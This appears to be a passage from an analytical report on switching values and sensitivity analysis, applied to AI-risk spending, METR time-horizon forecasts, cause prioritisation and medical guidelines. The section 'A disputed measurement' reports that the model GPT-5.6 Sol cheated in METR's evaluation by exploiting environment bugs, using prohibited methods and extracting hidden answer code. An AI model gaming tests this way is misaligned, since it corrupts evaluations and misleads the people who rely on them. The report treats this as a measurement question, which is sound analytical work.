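Optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year in the baseline case and 8.3% if the risk is halved. Jones also runs a Monte Carlo model with 10 million draws, in which the risk ranges from 0% to 2% and the share of it that spending can remove ranges from 0% to 100%. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP across the draws. It is zero in a third of them and at least 1% of GDP in 65%, so only about 2% fall in between. A small change in this model's inputs can therefore move recommended spending from nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

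These results appear to contain a units error. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. That reduction is worth 0.33% of 120 years of GDP, or 0.4 years, which is a quarter of the cost. The recommended spending also exceeds the 0.6 years that people would pay to remove all the removable risk. The likely cause is that the March 2025 draft measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years. Jones avoids this in his introduction by spreading the willingness to pay over the years before the risk arrives.

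Putting both quantities in ten-year units divides the value of life by ten, which lowers the left side of the condition from 4.2 to 0.42. The table gives each input's switching value for the conclusion "some spending is worthwhile", before and after this correction.

| Input | Baseline | Switching value in the draft | Switching value with matching units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending (δ0) | 1% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
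| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 12% | None (above 100%) |
| Share of removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 15% | 81% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $2.4 million | $24 million |

Every baseline in the draft is well above its switching value, but once the units are made to match, they all fall below it and the best level of spending is zero. The abstract of Jones's published chapter still includes the claim that most of the cases considered justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, but the draft's calculations don't support it.

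Large spending can still be reasonable after the correction. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a 5% risk, the best level of spending in the corrected model is 8.3% of GDP a year, although the researchers' estimates weren't limited to the next decade. Concern for future people also justifies more spending. If the next generation is as numerous as the present one and each newborn's life counts for twice an adult's remaining life, the value at stake triples. The left side then rises to 1.27, and spending nearly 3% of GDP is best even with a 1% risk.

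A result of zero also does not show that a $10 billion programme would be wasted. In Jones's formula, the first dollar is only slightly more effective than a dollar spent after the first 1% of GDP. Applied to the US, his baseline implies that $10 billion spread over the decade would lower the risk by about 1.2 in a million, which is below even the simple threshold of 3 in a million. Shulman and Thornley instead expect the best projects to be cheap and returns to fall steeply after those are funded. If they are right, a government could reject spending 1% of GDP and still have good reason to fund the first few billion dollars of research.

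### How a forecast changes the choice

The value of a programme can also depend on when advanced AI arrives. Suppose a funder can afford one of two programmes. The fast one improves the safety of current systems and does one unit of good in any case. The slow one trains new researchers and does three units of good, but only if advanced AI takes more than five years to arrive. The slow programme is better when

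3 × chance that AI takes more than five years > 1

so the switching value of that chance is 1/3.

A forecaster who reports only a median date hasn't given the funder this number. If advanced AI has the same chance of arriving in every year that it hasn't yet arrived, the arrival time has an exponential distribution. With a median of m years,

chance that AI takes more than five years = 2^(−5 / m)

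This equals 1/3 when m is 5 / log2(3), or about 3.2 years. The slow programme can therefore be the better choice even when AI will probably arrive before it pays off.

Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that advanced AI comes very late, perhaps because current methods stop improving. The other 80% still follows an exponential distribution, so the condition for breaking even becomes

0.2 + 0.8 × 2^(−5 / m) = 1/3

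Solving gives 5 / log2(6), or 1.9 years, as the median of the other 80%. The median of the whole forecast is 2.7 years. The table compares these results with two log-normal forecasts, where σ is again the spread.

| Shape of the forecast | Overall median at which the programmes tie |
|---|---|
| Exponential, with a 20% chance of very late arrival | 2.7 years |
| Exponential | 3.2 years |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 3.3 years |
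| Log-normal, σ = 0.25 | 4.5 years |

A forecast with an earlier median can still favour the slower programme. A funder with a plain exponential forecast and a median of 3.0 years should choose the fast programme, but one with a median of 2.8 years and a 20% chance of very late arrival should choose the slow one. The median alone would settle the choice only if the slow programme did exactly twice as much good as the fast one. The switching value would then be 1/2, and the funder would only need to know whether the median was above five years, whatever the distribution.

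The sharp switch also depends on having to choose only one programme. Suppose the funder can divide the money and each programme has diminishing returns, so that quadrupling its budget doubles the good it does. The best share for the slow programme is then

(3P)² / ((3P)² + 1)

where P is the chance that AI takes more than five years. The share is 36% when P is 1/4, 50% when P is 1/3, and 69% when P is 1/2. Moving past the switching value now changes the budget a little instead of reversing it, and the funder loses less by getting the forecast wrong.

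### Comparing AI risk with other causes

A charity that could fund malaria nets or farm animal welfare needs more than a programme that covers its cost. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built an online cross-cause model in which users can change the assumptions behind such comparisons, including the chance that a project to reduce existential risk has any effect and the chance that it backfires. It has also studied how the ranking of causes depends on attitudes to risk, notably in Laura Duffy's 2023 report *How Can Risk Aversion Affect Your Cause Prioritization?*

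One such attitude is a dislike of spending money and achieving nothing. A simple way to represent it is to replace a probability p with p^a, where a is 1 for someone who cares only about the average result and higher for someone more averse to failure. Shulman and Thornley's figures can illustrate the effect. Their measures have a 0.1% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill about 183 million Americans. The alternative is to spend the same $400 billion on saving lives for certain at $7 million each, which saves about 57,000. Leaving out discounting, the two are equal when

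0.001^a × 183 million = 57,000

which gives a = 1.17. On average the catastrophe measures save more than three times as many lives, but a slight aversion to failure is enough to reverse the ranking. When a is 2, they count for only 183 lives. If the chance of preventing a catastrophe is 0.5% instead, the switching value of a rises to 1.52.

Another kind of risk aversion has the opposite effect. Someone may give extra weight to the worst outcomes for the world, whoever is responsible for them. This person applies the exponent a to the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, which the measures raise from 98.15% to 98.25%. If a is 2, the improvement counts for almost twice as much as it does for someone who is neutral about risk. A switching value for the funder's risk aversion is therefore useful only once the funder has said which risk matters, wasting the money or living through a disaster.

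Comparisons become even more sensitive when most of the benefit lies in the distant future. Shulman and Thornley leave that future out of their main calculation and count only what citizens would be willing to pay for it. If Americans would pay an average of $5 each a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges designed to help survivors rebuild civilisation. A refuge programme that costs $1 billion a year would break even if they were willing to pay an average of about $3 each a year.

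The philosopher Christian Tarsney counts future lives directly in "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism". He compares spending on existential risk with spending that helps people now, and allows for later events that could wipe out the effect of the existential-risk spending. The important input is r, the yearly chance of such an event. In one of his models, civilisation stays about the same size, so the expected benefit is proportional to 1/r. In the other, civilisation spreads through space in every direction, so its size grows with the cube of time. In a simplified version of that model, the expected benefit is proportional to 1/r⁴.

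This difference in the exponent greatly affects how far r can rise before the ranking reverses. Suppose that, at the baseline value of r, work on existential risk does 10,000 times as much good as the alternative. The ranking then reverses when r reaches 10,000 times its baseline if civilisation stays the same size, but only ten times its baseline if civilisation spreads through space.

A switching value for r also assumes that r has a single known value. Suppose there is a 1% chance that r is a hundred times lower than the baseline. This possibility roughly doubles the expected benefit in the first model and multiplies it by about a million in the second. Tarsney concludes that the case for prioritising the long term looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits. Someone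 unwilling to act on such probabilities could therefore accept every number in his model and still choose to fund the malaria nets.

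## Judging and reporting how near a conclusion is to changing

A margin measures how far an input would have to move to change a conclusion, but not whether it could plausibly move that far. In the arrival-time example, the claim that a 167-hour time horizon arrives before the end of 2027 has a margin of 39% on the doubling time and 65% on the starting horizon. The starting horizon is still more likely to reverse the claim, because its estimate is much less precise. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, while its interval for the starting horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. On a log scale, the doubling time is 3.2 standard deviations from its switching value and the starting horizon is 1.6.

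### Estimates, intervals and probabilities

The quickest check is whether the published estimates fall above or below the switching value. For the doubling time, that value is 183 days. METR's estimates of 89, 131 and 165 days are below it, and the estimates of 196 and 207 days for the whole period since 2019 are above it. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that relays a report by The Information, gives a figure of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, from METR's November update.

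Four estimates fall on one side and two on the other, but the count means little because all six come from METR's measurements and share many of the same models. The two long estimates differ from the other four because they include the slower years before 2023.

The same check works for the starting horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. With a doubling time of 131 days, two months of growth would multiply the horizon by only 1.4. An analyst who suspects that the jump was partly noise could start from GPT-5.2's six hours and add two months of normal growth, which gives about 8 hours, still well above the switching value of 4.2.

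A stated interval gives a stricter test if the analyst knows which errors it covers. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days excludes the switching value, but it doesn't cover the choice of period or tasks, and changing either could reverse the conclusion. Medical trials have the same problem. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017) warn in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis* that a large trial can give a precise estimate and still be so biased that the true value lies outside its 95% interval.

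The analyst can also estimate the probability of crossing, which is the chance that the input's true value lies beyond the switching value. This requires a full distribution for the input. The next table uses log-normal distributions with medians at the baselines and spreads taken from METR's intervals.

| Input | Baseline | 95% interval | Switching value | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
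| Doubling time | 131 days | 107–161 days | 183 days | under 0.1% |
| Starting horizon | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 4.2 hours | 5% |

Both percentages depend on the chosen distribution. METR's interval for the starting horizon is lopsided, and its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 19 hours. Centring the distribution there lowers the chance of crossing from 5% to 1%. For the doubling time, using the wider spread of σ = 0.25 from earlier in the report raises the chance from under 0.1% to 9%. Forecasters who report a probability of crossing should therefore also state the distribution they used.

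### A disputed measurement

Sometimes the baseline is in dispute. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

METR's standard practice is to count such attempts as failures, which gives a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours. If they count as successes, the horizon exceeds 270 hours. If METR leaves them out, several of the most informative long tasks have no data, and the estimate is 71 hours with a very wide interval. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

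Whether this matters depends on the conclusion rule. From 26 June 2026, when METR published the evaluation, 553 days remain until the end of 2027. The lowest starting horizon that still reaches 167 hours in time is

switching horizon = 167 × 2^(−553 / D)

This is 9.0 hours at a doubling time of 131 days and 23.6 hours at 196 days.

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon (95% interval) | Arrival at 131 days | Arrival at 196 days |
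|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours (5–40) | November 2027 | July 2028 |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours (13–11,400) | December 2026 | February 2027 |
| As success | over 270 hours | Already reached | Already reached |

With a doubling time of 131 days, all three estimates are above 9 hours, so the claim holds however METR scores the cheating. Ordinary measurement error could still reverse it. If the true value were at the lower bound of 5 hours, arrival would be delayed until April 2028. A log-normal distribution with a median of 11.3 hours and the spread of METR's interval gives about a 33% probability of a value below 9 hours. If the doubling time is also uncertain, with σ = 0.25, the chance of a late arrival rises to about 38%.

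With a doubling time of 196 days, the switching horizon lies between 11.3 and 71 hours, so the conclusion depends on the scoring. The same is true of any doubling time between 142 and 448 days. The lower end of that range is close to the baseline. Applying METR's later statistical fix to its January estimate gives a doubling time of roughly 137 days, which raises the switching horizon to 10.2 hours, only about 10% below 11.3.

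METR also has reason to doubt the highest figure because Sol's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend suggest that its abilities are not far beyond those of other leading models. The trend also provides a rough estimate of Sol's horizon that doesn't depend on how METR treats its cheating. If the horizon was 12 hours when Opus 4.6 came out in February, it would have grown to about 25 hours by 26 June at a doubling time of 131 days, or about 20 hours at 196 days. The switching horizon is 9 hours for the shorter doubling time and 24 hours for the longer one, so the estimate is well above the threshold in the first case and just below it in the second. A better estimate of the doubling time would therefore do more to settle the claim than deciding how to treat the cheating.

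Newer measurements may make the dispute irrelevant. Faisal reports that METR now finds that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The switching horizon is about 30 hours, assuming a doubling time of 196 days and counting from Astra's release on 3 September 2026. A working week of 40 hours would exceed that. But "about a working week" is a rounded figure that has passed through two news outlets, and if the actual horizon is below 30 hours, the conclusion would again depend on the doubling time.

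### Probability and cost of crossing

An input can be close to its switching value without being important. Suppose one input has a 40% chance of being past its switching value, and the resulting mistake would cost £1 million. Another has a 5% chance, but the mistake would cost £50 million. The average loss is £0.4 million for the first and £2.5 million for the second, so the second deserves about six times as much attention even though it is less likely to be past its switching value.

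Multiplying the probability by the cost gives the value of information, which is the average gain from learning the input's true value before deciding. This is also the most worth spending on research into that input. A £1 million study would be a waste of money for the first input, even if it removed all uncertainty, but could be a bargain for the second.

This value can be small near a threshold, as it is for the funder in the previous section who must choose between a fast programme and a slow one. The fast programme does one unit of good. The slow one does three, but only if advanced AI takes more than five years, so the programmes tie when the chance of that is 1/3. Suppose the funder thinks a new forecasting study is equally likely to put the chance at 30% or 40%. The funder's present estimate is then 35%, which slightly favours the slow programme. The study has a 50% chance of reversing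 the choice, but switching to the fast programme would gain only 1 − 3 × 0.30 = 0.1 units. The study is therefore worth 0.05 units, or 5% of what the fast programme achieves.

Large stakes have the opposite effect. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion of measures against catastrophes would break even if they lowered the risk over the decade by 0.062 percentage points. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the measures do nothing and a 25% chance that they lower the risk by 0.5 points. The expected reduction is 0.125 points, about twice the switching value, so the government should pay for the measures even though they probably do nothing. Learning in advance whether they work would have a 75% chance of saving the $400 billion, so it would be worth $300 billion.

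James Felli and Gordon Hazen proposed using the value of information to measure how sensitive a decision is, and reanalysed three published medical decisions in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (1998). Earlier measures, including distance to a threshold, consider only how likely the decision is to change, not how much would be lost by keeping the original choice. Because that loss is often small, Felli and Hazen conclude that such measures can "dramatically overstate" a decision's sensitivity.

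Felli and Hazen give a fuller example in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (1999). An earlier study had compared treatments for a throat cancer and recommended surgery followed by radiation, which gave patients an average of 108 quality-adjusted weeks of life. Its threshold analysis flagged five inputs as important, especially how much adding radiation to surgery improved survival. Felli and Hazen gave the inputs probability distributions and calculated the value of knowing each one.

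| What the doctors learn | Gain in quality-adjusted weeks |
|---|---|
| Any one of the five flagged inputs | under 1.3 |
| Survival and quality of life after radiation | 3.6 |
| All the uncertain inputs together | 6.1 |

The earlier study had not flagged the most valuable single input, the chance of disease-free survival after radiation. Felli and Hazen present this as a failure of conventional methods, but the tests they list from that study never varied this input. A threshold calculation might have revealed its importance. They have stronger evidence that conventional methods produce false alarms, since all five inputs the study did flag turned out to be worth little.

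Felli and Hazen's results also depend on distributions they chose themselves, using the ranges and comments in the original study. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) takes up their measure and notes that engineers and environmental scientists have made little use of it. In AI forecasting, people often dispute the distributions themselves. Forecasters can calculate a switching value without them, but they need them to decide which input to study next.

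The harm from crossing a switching value also depends on who uses the conclusion. If the claim "a 167-hour horizon arrives before the end of 2027" turns out to be false, it does harm only if someone has acted on it. An analyst who wants to calculate the value of a better forecast therefore has to specify a decision first.

### Threshold analysis in medicine

Health researchers have developed a standard way to report switching values. Doctors often have a choice of many treatments, but each trial compares only a few, so researchers use a network meta-analysis to combine the trials and estimate how every treatment compares with every other. A flaw in one trial can then affect the ranking of treatments that the trial didn't include.

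Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016), in *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, ask how large the bias in a piece of evidence would have to be to change the recommendation, and what the new recommendation would be. Their method changed the data step by step until the recommendation changed. Phillippo and colleagues replaced this search with a formula. For each rival treatment,

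threshold = lead of the recommended treatment / influence of the evidence on that lead

The influence is how much the lead shrinks when the estimate from that evidence changes by one unit. The smallest threshold in each direction is the change in the estimate at which a rival first overtakes the recommended option. Adding these thresholds to the estimate gives an "invariant interval", within which the estimate can move without changing the recommendation.

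*Threshold Analysis as an Alternative to GRADE for Assessing Confidence* (Phillippo, Dias and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a UK guideline on social anxiety. The guideline draws on 100 studies of 41 treatments, which directly compare 84 pairs of treatments. Group cognitive behavioural therapy combined with the antidepressant phenelzine had the largest effect, reducing symptoms by 1.68 standard deviations compared with placebo.

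The recommendation was most sensitive to the evidence comparing this treatment with another labelled 31. The estimate was −0.88, where negative numbers favour the recommended treatment. If it rose by 0.46 to −0.42, cognitive therapy would become the best choice. A fall of any size would leave the recommendation unchanged because it would strengthen the evidence for the leading treatment, so the invariant interval has an upper limit of −0.42 and no lower limit.

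Only five of the 84 comparisons had a threshold below 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call a large effect. Phillippo and colleagues judged that errors large enough to reach the thresholds in the other 79 were too unlikely to matter. But the 0.8 cut-off describes the size of treatment effects, not how wrong trials tend to be. The researchers also recommend using research on the size of past biases, which is a better guide where it exists.

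The direction of an error matters as much as its size. Patients usually know that they are receiving therapy, so trials may exaggerate its effect. To change the recommendation, trials would have to overestimate the effect of all the psychological treatments by 1.54 standard deviations, or underestimate it by only 0.66. Reporting only the smaller number would make the recommendation look more fragile than it is, because trials are more likely to overestimate the effect.

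A guideline on migraine was less secure. It recommended any drug that prevented at least half a headache day a month more than placebo and came within half a day of the best drug. Three drugs qualified, and a change of 0.09 days a month (about two hours) in one comparison would have added a fourth. That margin is very small, but crossing it would only have given patients one more option of similar benefit.

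*Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations*, a later study on preventing accidents to young children, found that seven of the 15 trials had 95% intervals that extended past the invariant interval. Chance error in any one of these seven trials could have been enough to change which programme came out best.

Phillippo and colleagues also compared their thresholds with GRADE, a system for rating the quality of medical evidence. In the migraine guideline, the ratings had no visible relation to the thresholds. The quality of evidence may not show how much it affects a recommendation.

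An AI forecaster could use the same format. In the arrival-time example, the invariant interval for the doubling time has an upper limit of 183 days and no lower limit, and METR's interval fits inside it. With a doubling time of 131 days, the invariant interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon starts at 9 hours and has no upper limit. METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours extends below it.

### Errors that distort a margin

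An analyst who chooses the conclusion rule after seeing the result can produce almost any margin. The example's baseline arrival date is 18 June 2027. In the next table, only the deadline changes.

| Deadline | Switching value of the doubling time | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2027 | 134 days | +2% |
| End of 2027 | 183 days | +39% |
| End of 2028 | 279 days | +113% |

The forecast looks fragile in the first row and robust in the last, so sceptics and supporters could each pick the row that suits them. Phillippo and colleagues advise guideline writers to settle the decision rule before the analysis. For a forecast, that means writing down the deadline, the target and how the target will be measured.

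The measurement method can matter a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places an AI model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. At the model's launch, OpenAI claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that this score came from a setup in which the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next. The same model scored 62.7% in the standard test, which removes that memory so that models from different companies can be compared fairly.

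Suppose someone had predicted that a model would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. Astra passes in one setup and falls 27 points short in the other. Both scores are correct, so running the test again wouldn't settle whether the prediction came true. The cheating dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol is a little easier to resolve, because METR's standard practice was already to count cheating as failure. That is a good reason to use 11.3 hours as the baseline, even though METR doesn't consider that figure robust.

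Another error is to vary the inputs while leaving a doubtful model structure fixed. In the *AI 2027* model, the starting horizon had an almost unlimited margin that came from the form of the equation. The arrival-time formula has its own questionable assumption, that the doubling time stays constant. To test it, suppose each doubling takes d times as long as the one before. Then

arrival time = 131 × (d^3.80 − 1) / (d − 1)

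If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last (d = 1.1), the target arrives after 572 days, at the end of August 2027. The conclusion still holds, because the switching value of d is about 1.24. But the slowdown also affects the other margins. It lowers the switching value of the first doubling time, the most important input, from 183 to 159 days. That removes about half the margin and puts the switching value inside METR's interval of 107 to 161.

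This test covers only a gradual slowdown, not a plateau. Phillippo and colleagues' formula also makes the questionable assumption that the true differences between trials have a known, fixed spread. They advise analysts to repeat the calculation with other plausible spreads.

A switching value is also subject to the uncertainty in its inputs. The figure of 9 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on a doubling time of 131 days. Across METR's interval for the doubling time, the switching horizon ranges from 4.6 to 15.4 hours. The standard estimate of 11.3 hours is inside that range, so it exceeds the switching value only if the doubling time is below 142 days.

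Even with a known doubling time, a starting horizon of 9.1 hours puts arrival on 28 December 2027, and one of 8.8 hours puts it on 3 January 2028. Reporting the switching value as "about 9 hours", with the arrival dates on either side, avoids implying that the six-day difference matters.

### A model report

A useful report lets readers replace the analyst's judgment with their own. It should include the exact rule and the baselines, so someone with a different estimate can see which side of the switching value that estimate falls on. It should also give the worst plausible combination of inputs.

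For the arrival-time example, one such combination takes the unfavourable end of both of METR's intervals, a doubling time of 161 days and a starting horizon of 5.3 hours:

arrival time = 161 × log2(167 / 5.3) = 801 days

That is mid-April 2028, so the claim fails. Such an extreme pair would be very unlikely if the two errors were independent, but they may not be, because both inputs come from the same measurements.

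The report should also list what the model leaves out. The largest omission here is the difference between METR's tasks and ordinary work. As Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*, the tasks are scored automatically, don't involve other people or AI agents, and seldom require careful use of a limited resource or penalize a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. The objection doesn't support a conclusion that strong, since METR's measurements are still evidence about the kind of tasks it tests. But a conclusion about a 167-hour horizon on those tasks doesn't extend to a month of work in any job.

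METR's November results support the narrower reading. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics partly by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. That method is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take a long time to confirm.

The following report uses METR's figures from early 2026 and mentions the November figures as newer evidence.

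| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion rule | A released AI model has a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours by 31 December 2027, on software tasks like those in METR's January 2026 set, with cheating counted as failure |
| Baseline | Doubling time of 131 days; starting horizon of 12 hours on 5 February 2026; arrival on 18 June 2027 |
| Switching value | Doubling time of 183 days, or starting horizon of 4.2 hours |
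| Margin | +39% on the doubling time; −65% on the starting horizon |
| Evidence for the conclusion | METR's 95% intervals, 107–161 days and 5.3–66 hours, exclude both switching values; Faisal reports a doubling time of about 110 days and a horizon of about a working week in November |
| Evidence against it | The trend since 2019, with a doubling time of 196 days, gives February 2028; the interval from METR's older tasks, 129–211 days, includes the switching value |
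| Worst plausible combination | Doubling time of 161 days and starting horizon of 5.3 hours; arrival in mid-April 2028, so the conclusion fails |
| What the model omits | A lasting slowdown or a plateau; gaps between model releases; a deliberate pause in development; work that requires judgment or cooperation |
| Result | The target arrives in time if the pace since 2023 continues, but not if progress returns to its average since 2019 |
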